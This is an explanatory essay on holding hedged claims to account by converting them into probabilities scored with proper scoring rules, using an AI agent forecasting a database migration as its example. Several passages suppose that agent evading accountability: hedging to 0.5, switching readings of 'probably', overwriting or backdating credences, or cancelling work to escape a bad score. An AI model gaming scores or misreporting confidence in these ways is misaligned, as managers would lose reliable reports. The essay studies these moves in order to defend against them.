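# Turning hedged claims into probabilities scored by proper scoring rules

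## What is a hedged claim, and how does it avoid commitment?

A hedged claim is a statement that a speaker qualifies so that nobody can fully hold them to it. Examples include "This will probably work," "It may be that the supplier is late," and "She left, I think." Many hedges are honest, since people are seldom certain of what they say. But hedging also suits people who want to join a discussion without ever having to answer for a mistake.

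One remedy is for the speaker to attach an explicit probability to the claim. Once the outcome is known, a judge grades that probability with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives speakers their best expected score when they report the probability they actually believe. This remedy draws on argumentation theory, the linguistics of hedging and the study of forecasting.

Suppose a manager asks the AI agent that looks after a company's software when the migration of the company's records to a new database will be complete. The agent answers that it "will probably be more or less done by 1 March". On 1 March, only some of the records have moved. "Probably" and "more or less" are different kinds of hedge, and each makes it hard for the manager to say whether the agent was wrong.

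### The commitment store

An agent that hedges avoids the commitment that a flat statement normally brings. The philosopher Charles Hamblin gave an influential account of this commitment in *Fallacies* (1970), where he described dialogue as a game with a public record. *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System* (Walton, 2011) sets out the rules. Two players, White and Black, take turns. Each has a commitment store, a running list of the statements that player has publicly accepted, and the players' moves add statements to the lists or remove them. A player becomes committed to a statement by making it, by agreeing to it when the other player makes it, or by accepting other statements from which it clearly follows. Commitment need not match belief, because the store records only what a player accepts publicly, even if he privately doubts it.

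In Hamblin's game, asserting A puts A into the speaker's store, and saying "No commitment A" removes it. A player can say "Why A?" to challenge the other player to argue for A. The challenged player may assert A again, withdraw it, or offer a premise B along with the statement that if B then A. Players can also ask whether a statement is true. If a player's store contains both A and its denial, the other player can say "Resolve A" to make them give up one of the two.

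Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe built on this in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). In one of their systems, a player whose assertion is challenged must give at least one argument for it at the next move, so repeating it is no longer enough. They also separated assertions from mere concessions. Krabbe explains in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (1999) that someone who asserts a statement takes on a burden of proof, while someone who merely concedes it lets the other side use it as a premise but doesn't have to defend it. If Peter asks Olga whether the almanac is right and she agrees that it is, he cannot then demand that she prove it.

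Commitments matter because retracting them has consequences. In one of Krabbe's dialogues, Peter asserts that the fine skating weather is holding, Olga asks why, and Peter says "Well, maybe not". He may retract the assertion without justifying himself, but he loses the dispute. Withdrawing a supporting reason has milder consequences, though it also removes the other premises that worked together with that reason and any reasons the player gave in its support. A player may withdraw some concessions, which Krabbe calls presumptions, only by giving grounds. Krabbe recommends making retraction "just a bit costly", because a discussant who never retracts anything is unreasonable and one who retracts freely leaves the opponent nothing to build on.

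Researchers now run games of this kind with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, staged 192 debates on British politics between humans and models in various pairings. A model labelled each sentence as one of six moves (claim, why, concede, retract, since, question) and updated the stores to match. A speaker lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting their own. Crowdworkers who read excerpts ranked all nine model set-ups above all thirteen humans for persuasiveness, but a human ranked first by formal wins and losses. The formal ranking leaves room for evasion because each model judged whether it had itself conceded or retracted, and a model that did not register either move could not easily lose.

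None of the six moves includes a degree of confidence, so when a speaker says "probably", the word is lost unless it is recorded as part of the statement.

### Why "probably" leaves so little to hold

Suppose Peter had said that the fine skating weather was *probably* holding, and the next morning brought a thaw. He could admit the thaw and keep his earlier statement, because "probably P" is compatible with both P and not-P. The thaw would put no contradiction into his store, so Olga could not use "Resolve" against him. She could still argue that continued frost was unlikely on the evidence Peter had, but that is much harder to show, and the thaw alone is not enough.

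Hedged sentences also have two readings, and a speaker can switch between them. Benton and van Elswyk (2020), in *Hedged Assertion*, use the example "Jane probably left the party". When it answers "Who probably left the party?", it is a claim about a probability, and anyone who replies "That's false" has to go on to say that her leaving is improbable. When it answers "Who left the party?", it is a claim about Jane, made with less than full commitment, and "That's false. Only Jack left" is an acceptable reply. The manager who asks about the migration wants the second kind of answer. If the date passes and the work is unfinished, the agent can switch to the first reading and say it only claimed that finishing on time was likely.

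Even on the reading that concerns Jane herself, the opponent has less to challenge. In *Hedging in discourse*, van Elswyk argues that an unhedged statement signals that the speaker knows it to be true, and that a hedge replaces this signal with a weaker one. If someone says "The monstera wilted", it is natural to ask "How do you know?" The question no longer fits if they say "The monstera wilted, I think", because they haven't claimed to know. Likewise, "I don't know. But the monstera wilted" sounds like a contradiction, while "I don't know. But I think the monstera wilted" does not. Philosophers disagree about whether such examples show that knowledge is the standard for unhedged assertion, but whatever the standard is, the hedged sentence sounds as if it aims for a lower one. The opponent can still ask "What makes you think so?", but a modest reason is enough of an answer.

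Benton and van Elswyk propose that a speaker's responsibility for a claim varies with the strength of the position the speaker claims to be in, but they acknowledge that this leaves open how the two vary together, and so how much a hedge lowers responsibility. In *Hedged testimony*, van Elswyk argues that a hedge also changes which attitudes the listener has warrant to form. So when the manager hears "probably" from an agent, the assurance is weaker and the agent accepts less responsibility, but neither reduction is quantified.

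A careful witness may hedge an answer that hurts their side. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (Zheng, Li and Beaver, 2026) treats cross-examination as managing commitments and sorts each answer by whether it helps or harms the side the witness represents. In one murder trial, a defence expert who maintained that the police had coerced the defendant was asked whether anything in the record showed officers feeding the defendant a detail of the crime. He answered, "Perhaps there is no such record." The researchers class this answer as harmful to the defence, but judge that "Perhaps" reduces the damage by making the concession look less firm. This is an analyst's reading of a single exchange, and it does not measure how the answer affected the jurors.

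Speakers hedge for several reasons, including self-protection. Viadrina's *Hedging*, a survey of the linguistic literature, notes that a hedging speaker who turns out to be wrong can say that the claim was only tentative. It also covers research that explains hedges by politeness, the wish to spare the listener's feelings, and solidarity with the listener. Because the same words serve all of these purposes, a listener usually cannot tell from "probably" alone whether the speaker is being careful or evasive. An advantage of asking for a number is that the listener doesn't have to decide which, since the request is the same either way.

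### Hedges on confidence and hedges on content

The probability can replace only one of the agent's two hedges. The Viadrina survey describes a 1982 study of how physicians talk to one another, in which Prince, Frader and Bosk distinguished shields from approximators. A shield shows how far the speaker stands behind a statement without changing the statement, as in "I think his feet were blue". An approximator changes the statement itself, as in "His feet were sort of blue". Both appear in a law paper passage quoted in University of Oxford's *Textual Example*, a teaching page on academic writing. The passage uses a shield when it suggests that "it might be that" courts decide some cases differently, and its description of certain earlier results as "somewhat less convincing" contains an approximator.

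In the migration claim, "probably" is the shield and "more or less" is the approximator. Without "probably", the claim is still a complete statement, which the agent believes to some degree that it has not disclosed. That degree of belief, written as a probability from 0 to 1, is a credence, and "probably" expresses it without giving its value. "More or less" instead leaves unclear what counts as done, so an agent that tells the manager it is 80 per cent sure the migration will be "more or less done" can still disagree with the manager on 1 March about whether it is.

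A speaker can shield a statement without disclosing any credence, even a vague one. Van Elswyk's example is "Theresa thinks the monstera wilted", which weakly answers the question of which plant wilted but implies nothing about the speaker's own view. An agent that reports that the database vendor expects to finish by 1 March has done the same thing, so the manager still has to ask what the agent itself thinks.

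The other complication is the linguist Skelton's objection that the division between shields and approximators holds up only in the abstract and describes sentences better than it describes people talking. The Viadrina survey readily agrees, and he has a point. "It's basically there" might mean that the work is nearly complete, or that the speaker is nearly sure it is complete. The division is still useful for scoring, because an approximator has to be defined, while a shield has to be given a probability. If it is unclear which one a speaker has used, somebody has to ask the speaker.

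### The countermeasure in four steps

Applied to the migration, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Fix the proposition. The manager and the agent agree in advance on a statement that will turn out plainly true or plainly false, and on how to check it. "More or less done by 1 March" might become "by midnight on 1 March every customer record is in the new database and the old one accepts no further changes".
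2. State a credence. The agent says how likely it thinks that statement is, for instance 0.8. It has to choose the figure itself, because listeners do not agree on what number "probably" stands for.
3. Resolve the claim. After the deadline someone carries out the agreed check and records the statement as true or false. This finding is the resolution.
4. Score the report. A scoring rule, which is a formula fixed beforehand, turns the reported credence and the resolution into a score.

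A recent debate format for language models comes close to the first step. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) had three models discuss medical questions. Each model had to state its reasoning as single, falsifiable claims, name a medical fact in support of each, and say whether it agreed with particular claims by the others. When models reached the same answer, their reasoning was much more alike than in ordinary debate. This suggests that models can work under a rule against vague claims. The study measured agreement between the models, and the format included neither credences nor scores, so the result isn't evidence that the claims were any truer.

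Like "probably", a probability of 0.8 that the migration will succeed is consistent with either outcome. If the migration fails, the agent can correctly say that it allowed a 20 per cent chance of failure. But the probability is scored, so both outcomes now have consequences. If the migration fails, 0.8 scores worse than 0.6 but better than 0.99, and a success reverses that order. The agent can still retreat to 0.5, but it then gives up the good score it would have had for being confident and right. The speaker's responsibility already varied with confidence under the hedge, and scoring makes the amount explicit. A single failure does not show that the agent was wrong to say 0.8, because about one in five of the claims rightly given that probability will fail.

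This works only if speakers cannot expect a better score by reporting a credence they do not hold, so the choice of formula matters. The credence a speaker holds (p) is private, while the credence the speaker reports (q) is public and belongs in the commitment store with everything else the speaker has said. Hamblin's rules allow a player's commitments to differ from their beliefs. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The expected score is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the speaker actually thinks each one is. An exaggeration may still score better on a particular occasion.

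The score must also have consequences for the speaker, who otherwise has no reason to report one number over another. For people and firms, the obvious choice is a payment, such as a contractor's bonus that rises and falls with the score. For a language model, the score can be the reward that training uses to make some outputs more likely and others less. The score can also go into a published record, which takes little effort to keep. The manager could check how the agent's earlier estimates had scored before planning around its next one, and would give less weight to a 0.8 from an agent with a poor record.

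## How is a hedge turned into a credence that can be checked?

When an agent tells a manager that the migration will "probably" be done by 1 March, the manager can get a number for "probably" in three ways: by asking the agent for one, by looking the word up in a table they both accepted beforehand, or by having someone else read the message and estimate the probability the agent meant.

The simplest way to turn a hedge into a credence is to ask the agent for a probability. The agent chooses the number itself, so it can't later claim that it was misinterpreted. It can still misreport what it believes, stay close to 0.5 or refuse to answer, and whether it benefits from doing so depends on how the answers are scored. Some people object that a single number suggests more precision than the agent has.

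Speakers usually choose words over numbers when they are free to do so. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) cites a study of National Weather Service tweets in which 99.9 per cent of the probabilistic forecasts used verbal expressions. It also cites several experiments in which people preferred to send words but receive numbers, and Beyth-Marom's suggestion that some speakers like words because they are harder for others to check. If a speaker gives only a word, someone else has to supply the number.

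### How differently people read the same word

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate warning that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent's answer, 65:35 in favour of an attack, startled the official, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording without noticing that they disagreed about the forecast. Their answers ranged from 20:80 to 80:20.

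Kent admitted that analysts look, consciously or not, for wording that sounds definite but frees them from responsibility, and he counted "serious possibility" as an example. He was just as suspicious of "apparently", "suggests" and "reportedly", which hide whose judgement the reader is getting.

In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion piece to Kent's essay, Wark reported a survey that found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. People may not agree on "likely", since participants in a later study by Beyth-Marom gave it probabilities from about 0.3 to 0.8.

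### Fixing the meaning with a table

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded with a table. They first attached numbers to eleven phrases, decided that such fine distinctions went beyond the evidence, and started again from five probabilities. These were "almost certain" (93 per cent, give or take about 6), "probable" (75, give or take about 12), "chances about even" (50, give or take 10), "probably not" (30, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7, give or take 5). They reserved "possible" for things an analyst could neither rule out nor put odds on, and they banned adjectives in front of it, which ruled out "serious possibility". Colleagues whom Kent called "poets" objected that the scheme gave language false precision, and he gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary.

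Intelligence organisations later adopted tables of this kind anyway. In NATO's version, "likely" covers 60 to 90 per cent and "unlikely" covers 10 to 40. Whoever writes the table sets the range for each word, so the speaker chooses only the word. Scoring also requires the table's writers to pick one number from each range, such as the midpoint, which is 0.75 for "likely". A speaker who accepted the table in advance is scored on that number, even if they had a different one in mind.

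This still leaves some room for evasion. Two agents that think success 62 per cent and 88 per cent likely would both say "likely" and get the same score, although the manager might want a backup plan only in the first case. An agent can also use a phrase that the table omits, or combine hedges.

Suppose the agent says "I think it's very likely". In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled a table of 115 hedges from psychological studies, with an average of 336 human ratings per value. The table lists "I think" at 0.63 and "very likely" at 0.853. Duan and colleagues average the hedges in a statement, citing evidence that listeners do the same, which gives 0.74. Kent would have counted only "very likely", which gives 0.85. He noted that if both expressions carried odds, the reader would strictly have to multiply them, which gives 0.54 here, but he thought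 this ridiculous. A table therefore needs a fixed rule for combined hedges, so that the speaker can't pick whichever reading turns out best.

Readers also have to understand the words as the table defines them, and experiments suggest that they often don't. Mandel and Irwin tested this on 1,202 adults in Canada and the United States. Everyone first saw the NATO table, but about half of those whose forecast would use only words saw a version without numbers. They then read about a humanitarian crisis that threatened 1,000 civilians, and an analyst's forecast of how likely it was that half of them would survive (or, in another version, die). The forecast gave some participants a word ("likely" or "unlikely"), some the word followed by its numerical range, and some only the range. All of them gave their best estimate of the probability the analyst had in mind, and the lowest and highest it could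 be.

Among participants who had seen the full table, 40 per cent of best estimates fell inside the right range when the forecast used words alone, compared with 69 per cent when it gave the range, with or without the word. With words alone, the median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were both at or close to 50 per cent. Much of this came from people who answered fifty-fifty, as 37 per cent did when they read only words, compared with 9 per cent when they read both the word and the range and 6 per cent when they read only the range. The word "half" in the forecast may have prompted some of these answers, but the numerical formats still did better when Mandel and Irwin excluded them. Even with a range in front of them, nearly a third of people gave a best estimate outside it.

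Wintle, Fraser and colleagues found a similar result in an earlier experiment, reported in *Verbal probabilities* (2019). They showed 924 people sentences from real US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. The answers overlapped the official American ranges by 66 per cent on average when those numbers were in brackets beside the word, and by 32 per cent when participants saw no numbers. Putting the numbers behind a link, or in a box that appeared under the mouse pointer, did not substantially improve the overlap.

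So an agent that has a number in mind might as well state it. The table is more useful as a fallback when a speaker has given only a word, but the manager should then plan around the table's value instead of their own sense of what "likely" means.

### What the words mean when a language model uses them

A table of human averages may be a poor fit for an AI agent that uses the words differently from people. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models what probability each of eleven expressions stood for, as a whole number from 0 to 100, and repeated each question to get ten answers. They compared the answers with averages that Mosteller and Youtz had drawn from 20 studies of people. On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people and matched them closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but tended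 to rate the others as somewhat more probable. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people, though some people take the word to mean something near 0 and others something near 50. The upward shift seemed about 2 points larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but Petridis and colleagues consider this result only suggestive.

Their figures also show how much a probability can depend on phrasing. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, their values would add up to 100, but the human averages add up to 85. A translator who used those averages would read "failure is unlikely" as a probability of success 15 points higher than "success is likely". For the models, the difference was about 4 points. A speaker who knew this could sound more or less committed while appearing to make the same claim.

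Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model used the words consistently. They gave it a number, asked for a word that fitted, and then asked in a separate query what number that word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the starting number on average, and Claude Opus 4.5's were within 6.6. Four small models missed by more than 25 points, a larger error than they would have made by answering 50 every time. So the credence changes slightly even when the same strong model chooses the word and reads it back, and with a weak model it may not be recoverable at all.

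Duan and colleagues instead studied how well a model's hedges predict whether its answers are right. They had models answer questions using hedges, then fitted a value to each hedge that best predicted whether the answers were correct. For GPT-4o on one set of science questions, "almost certain" came out at 0.68, against 0.92 in the human table, "very likely" at 0.36, against 0.85, and "likely" at zero. Zero is hard to take literally, and three unrelated phrases share the value 0.355, so the exact figures probably depend partly on the fitting method and the few hundred questions used. But the human table did fail at least one test, in which Duan and colleagues applied it to GPT-4o's hedges on school mathematics problems and wrong answers tended to get higher confidence values than right ones.

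These findings are compatible with those of Petridis and colleagues. A model's interpretation of "very likely" can roughly match people's even if the model often attaches the phrase to wrong answers. A fitted table corrects for this, which helps a listener decide how far to trust the model. But the table is a poor basis for scoring the model, because it would convert an overconfident "very likely" to 0.36 and so remove the penalty for overconfidence. Scoring should instead use the value that the two sides agreed on for the phrase, so that a model that uses it too freely gets a worse score.

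### Reading a number out of a text

If a document's author did not agree to a table matching hedging words to probabilities, the remaining option is to ask readers what probability the document conveys. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, did this for 14 documents on international politics, including two US National Intelligence Estimates and nine forecasts by the company Stratfor. They extracted 237 predicted events, keeping close to the original wording. Readers with professional experience, mostly in intelligence or policy, set aside their own opinions and wrote down the probability they thought the document conveyed for each event. The researchers then averaged the answers. Separate raters, who saw neither the documents nor the probabilities, judged whether each event had happened.

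Three people read all 14 documents, and the probabilities they assigned agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement. They still differed consistently. One reader's probabilities averaged 0.71 and another's 0.62, so the same author would look bolder or more cautious depending on who did the reading.

The raters determined whether 187 of the events had happened. Of the 51 events to which readers had given a probability of about 0.9, 41 had happened, or 80 per cent. Across all levels, the inferred probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 0.11 on average. Lehner and colleagues take this as a sign that the method works, because studies of experts who gave their own numbers had found similar results. They put less weight on the errors of individual forecasts, because the forecasters had mostly chosen to write about events that were hard to predict.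 Most of the readings took place years after the events, when readers might have known the outcomes. But for three Stratfor documents, readers gave their probabilities in advance, and these matched the frequencies about as well as the rest.

An author whose forecasts score poorly by this method can fairly object that they never gave that number. An average of several readings need not be anyone's credence, and Kent's board showed how far a reader's number can be from the writer's. The method measures how well a document informs its readers, which may be enough to judge a publisher but not to show that a particular analyst was 85 per cent sure of something false.

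The same problem affects comparisons between forecasting methods. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, disputes a study that found the market's forecasts better than those in written intelligence reports. Five analysts who had no part in the reports inferred the reports' probabilities after stating their own forecasts on the same questions. Some of the error the study attributed to the reports could therefore have come from these analysts.

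A language model could do the reading more cheaply. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to judge how confident other models' hedged answers sounded, and compared its judgements with 100 of their own. The two sets ranked the answers in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The test was favourable because the answers came from a model trained to use hedges from a fixed table, and the human judgements followed the same published word values. A model may read hedges less accurately when it has its own estimate of whether the claim is true. According to Petridis and colleagues, Belem and colleagues found that models assign a higher probability to the same hedge when they judge the statement it is attached to as true, and that the effect is much larger than in people. A model that judged the migration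 likely to succeed might read too much confidence into the agent's "probably".

With this route the reader chooses the number, and the speaker can avoid being held to it by rejecting the reading once the outcome is known. That need not be dishonest. Lehner and colleagues expect forecasters to remember "fair chance" as having meant a high probability if the event happened and a low one if it did not. The manager can prevent this by asking the agent straight away, "I take that to mean 0.75. Is that right?" If the agent says yes, it is committed to 0.75. If it says no, the manager can ask for a better figure.

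### Writing a proposition that somebody can check

A credence can be scored only if people can tell whether the event happened. Stratfor forecast that the Iranian nuclear crisis would likely end with Tehran "backing down". Lehner and colleagues point out that if the parties negotiated a settlement, people could argue that Iran had backed down, that the other parties had, or that everyone had succeeded. When two of their raters both gave a definite verdict on an event, they agreed only 79 per cent of the time. For the prediction that Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq, one rater answered yes and the other no, so it was not scored.

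The agent's "more or less done by 1 March" would have the same problem. Requiring every customer record to be in the new database by midnight is much better, but it doesn't specify the time zone, whether a damaged record counts, or who checks. A fuller version could read as follows.

- **Proposition:** At 23:59 UTC on 1 March 2027, the old database refuses new entries, and every customer record in it is also in the new database with the same contents.
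- **Test:** At 23:59 an automatic job tries to add a record to the old database and saves a copy of both databases. The proposition is true if the old database rejects the record and a comparison of the copies finds nothing missing or altered.
- **Resolver:** Ruth Keller, the head of customer support, runs the comparison and records the result by 5 March.
- **Exceptions:** If the company's directors cancel the migration before the deadline, the claim is void. If the automatic job fails, Keller decides from the system logs.

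Without the saved copies, work finished overnight would pass a check made the next morning. Keller is a suitable resolver because she did not work on the migration and nobody will score her on it. Ideally, she should not see the agent's credence before she decides, just as Lehner and colleagues kept their raters from seeing the forecasts. The exception for cancellation covers only the directors' decisions because otherwise the agent could cancel or postpone the work to escape a bad score.

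If the agent meant "more or less" seriously, it can propose a looser test, for example that at least 99 per cent of the records have moved. This is a different proposition and needs its own credence, which should be at least as high as the credence that all of them have moved.

Forecast writers told Lehner and colleagues that demands for clarity stop them from saying what they mean. "Backing down" means that a government has accepted less than it wanted, and no simple test captures that. The migration has the same problem. If all the records arrived safely but the search function failed, the proposition would be true even though the staff couldn't work. The manager could add a second proposition about search, but the tests will never cover everything "done" means. The agent can still describe the work in its own words, as long as both sides know which proposition the score depends on.

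### Entering the credence in the commitment store

Once the proposition is fixed, the agent's credence can go into its commitment store. The entry should identify the proposition, its test, the credence and when the agent stated it. The agent has then publicly accepted "0.8 that the migration passes the test" and has to defend that figure.

The manager could challenge a flat assertion by saying that the migration might fail, but a credence of 0.8 already allows for that. The manager can instead ask why the figure is 0.8 rather than 0.6 or 0.95. The agent's reasons then have to support that level of confidence, whereas almost any favourable evidence would be enough for "probably". The agent might answer that eight of the company's last ten migrations finished on time. If the manager replied that those databases were much smaller, the agent would have to explain why size makes little difference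 or lower its figure. The manager can also enter a rival credence, such as 0.5, and have both scored against the outcome. "Resolve" is still useful when, for instance, the agent gives 0.8 to success and 0.4 to failure, which add up to more than 1.

Hamblin's rule for withdrawal needs changing because it would let an agent claim a high probability for weeks and then delete it just before the deadline.

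Suppose that on 11 January the agent enters 0.80 as its credence that the migration will meet its deadline. On 8 February a trial run damages some records, and the agent lowers the figure to 0.60. On 28 February the work is clearly going to be late, so it enters 0.05, and the next day the migration misses the deadline. If each figure overwrote the one before, the store would contain only 0.05, and the agent would seem to have foreseen the failure, even though the manager had spent four weeks planning around 0.80.

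The store should therefore keep every entry with its time, and a revision should add a new entry below the old one. The manager and the agent can then agree to score the credence that stood at the end of each day and average the scores. Over the 50 days from 11 January to 1 March, the credence would be 0.80 on 28 days, 0.60 on 20 and 0.05 on only 2. An agent that foresaw trouble but delayed its revision could expect a worse score for each day it waited. A withdrawal can also be added as a new entry, which ends the commitment from that moment but keeps the earlier days in the score.

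An agent should not be penalized merely for revising its credence. Peter lost the dispute when he retracted his claim about the skating weather, but an agent that lowers its credence after a bad trial run has done what the manager wants. A penalty for revising would give it a reason to keep reporting a credence it no longer held.

The manager's system should timestamp the entries so that the agent cannot backdate them. It should also preserve the wording of the proposition. If the two sides later agree to move the deadline to 15 March, that creates a new proposition with a new credence, and the agent's original credence for 1 March is still scored.

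## Why does a proper scoring rule reward the honest credence?

The manager needs a scoring rule under which the agent expects a better score from reporting its credence (p) than from reporting any other number (q). Some formulas that look reasonable fail this test.

### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier published the best-known solution in 1950. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit him as the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". His score is the squared gap between the report and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. It is a loss, so lower is better. An agent that reports 0.8 loses 0.04 if the migration succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. (Brier himself added up the squared gaps for both outcomes, which doubles every figure but doesn't change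 which report is best.)

Before the deadline, the agent can only work out its expected loss. It thinks the migration will succeed with probability p, which would cost it (1 − q)², and fail with probability 1 − p, which would cost it q². So:

expected loss = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q²

Adding p² and subtracting it again gives:

expected loss = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The agent's report affects only the (q − p)² term of its expected penalty, which is zero if the report is honest and positive otherwise. A misreport therefore raises the expected penalty by the square of its size, whether the agent overstates or understates its credence. Shifting the report by 0.2 from the credence adds 0.04, while rounding 0.72 to 0.7 adds only 0.0004, so the agent doesn't need to worry about the second decimal place.

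The rest of the expected loss, p(1 − p), comes from the agent's uncertainty. It is largest at p = 0.5, where even an honest agent expects to lose 0.25. The agent can reduce it by finding out more, but not by sounding more confident.

### The log score

The log score, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the speaker gave to what happened. That is ln q if the claim proves true and ln(1 − q) if it proves false. Scores are zero or negative, and higher is better. The expected score is:

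p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of the expected score as the report q changes is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), where p is the honest credence. The slope is positive when q is below p, zero when they are equal and negative when q is above p. The expected score is therefore highest when the report equals the honest credence.

Under the logarithmic score, an agent that believes p but reports q expects to lose p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) more than by reporting p. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Unlike the Brier penalty, it is not symmetric. An agent that believes 0.7 expects to lose 0.08 by reporting 0.5 but 0.15 by reporting 0.9.

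### A rule that rewards exaggeration

Scoring a report by its plain distance from the outcome rewards overstated confidence. Under this rule, an agent reporting 0.7 loses 0.3 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false. An agent with credence p who reports q has an expected loss of p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, or p + (1 − 2p)q, which changes at a constant rate as q moves. If p is above 0.5, the loss keeps falling until q reaches 1, so the agent does best by reporting complete certainty in any claim it considers more likely than not.

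The table gives the expected results for an agent that believes 0.7.

| Report | Linear loss | Brier loss | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −∞ |

The linear rule penalises forecasters for retreating to 0.5, but it also rewards them for overstating their confidence. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) gives the example of a forecaster who believes that tomorrow has a 70 per cent chance of sun, 20 per cent of cloud and 10 per cent of rain. If her score is the probability she gave to the actual weather, she scores 0.54 on average by reporting her beliefs honestly and 0.70 by claiming to be certain of sun.

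### What proper rules have in common

The Brier and log scores belong to an infinite family, and a graph shows what its members share. Put the speaker's credence p on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and the expected score on the vertical axis, with higher scores better. (For the Brier score, this means putting a minus sign in front of the loss.)

Each report q has two possible scores, one if the claim is false and one if it is true. On a graph with credence from 0 to 1 on the horizontal axis, each report has its own straight line, running from its score for false at the left edge to its score for true at the right edge. The height of the line at p is the score a speaker with credence p expects from reporting q.

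The expected score of an honest report, plotted against the speaker's credence, forms a curve. The line for a report of 0.5 meets this curve at p = 0.5, where that report is honest. If the line rose above the curve at another credence, a speaker with that credence would do better by reporting 0.5. So a rule is proper only if every line touches the curve without rising above it. This makes the curve convex, so it bends upwards like a bowl. If the curve has no straight stretches, each line touches it at only one point and the rule is strictly proper.

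Under the Brier score, honestly reporting a credence of p has an expected score of −p(1 − p). This curve is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and dips to −0.25 at p = 0.5. The line for a report of 0.5 is horizontal, because that report has an expected score of −0.25 whatever p is. At p = 0.7 the curve has risen to −0.21, so reporting 0.5 instead of 0.7 lowers the expected score by 0.04. The linear rule also has a bowl-shaped honest curve, but its lines cross the curve instead of just touching it, so exaggerating raises the expected score.

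Conversely, any bowl-shaped curve gives a proper rule. The tangent at the reported credence meets the edge at credence 0 at the score for a false claim, and the edge at credence 1 at the score for a true one. If G(q) is the height of the curve at the reported credence q and G′(q) is its slope there, the score is G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q) when the claim is true and G(q) − qG′(q) when it is false.

John McCarthy stated a version of this result in 1956 for claims with a finite number of outcomes, and Leonard Savage developed it in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, proved a more general version that also covers forecasts of quantities such as temperature. These results all concern the expected score. As *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) points out, they assume a speaker who maximises expected utility, so they do not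 guarantee honesty if the speaker has an outside stake in the report or is competing for a prize.

### How long it takes for a hedge to show

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.7 in each of a series of claims but reports 0.5 to be safe. Under the Brier score, this raises its expected penalty by 0.04 per claim, though the effect on any single claim is larger and can go either way. If the claim is true, the agent's penalty is 0.25 instead of the 0.09 it would have received for reporting 0.7, an increase of 0.16. If the claim is false, the penalty is 0.25 instead of 0.49, a decrease of 0.24.

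These two results are 0.40 apart and occur with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so the standard deviation of the difference is 0.40 × √0.21, or about 0.18. Over n independent claims, the standard error of the average difference is 0.18 divided by √n. When n is 84, the expected gap of 0.04 equals two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. Even then, the hedging agent would have the better total about one time in forty.

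In general, detecting that an agent believes p but reports q takes 16p(1 − p)/(p − q)² claims. An agent that believes 0.7 and reports 0.6 would need 336 claims, while one that believes 0.9 and reports 0.5 would need only about nine, so small misreports are much harder to detect than large ones. Multiplying every score by ten makes no difference, because it increases the noise as much as the gap. The log score doesn't help either, since detecting a report of 0.5 from an agent that believes 0.7 would take about 89 claims instead of 84.

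Few dialogues contain 84 checkable claims. In a conversation with ten, an agent that reports 0.5 throughout has a 15 per cent chance of scoring better than if it had been honest, and a 20 per cent chance of scoring the same. It still has a reason to be honest from the first claim, because every hedge worsens its expected score. But the manager can't tell from one conversation's score whether the agent was honest, so an agent that cares only about the manager's opinion may expect a small hedge to go unnoticed. Scores kept across many conversations give the manager better evidence of honesty.

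The claims also need to be independent. If ten of them depend on whether the same supplier delivers on time, they may all turn out true or all turn out false, and so provide little more evidence than one. Scoring the agent's credence on each of the 50 days before the migration deadline does not help either, because all 50 scores depend on a single outcome.

The manager also doesn't know that the agent believed 0.7, and so can't calculate what an honest report would have scored. The manager can, however, check whether about half of the claims given 0.5 prove true. If 70 per cent do, the discrepancy reaches two standard errors after about 25 claims, much sooner than the gap in scores does. But this is a test of calibration, which an agent can easily pass without saying anything useful.

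### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose the agent has credence 0.7 in half of its claims and 0.3 in the other half, and both credences are well calibrated. If it reports 0.5 for every claim, half of the claims will prove true, so its reports will be perfectly calibrated even though they hide which claims it thought more likely. Its average Brier penalty will be 0.25, whereas reporting its actual credences would have given 0.21.

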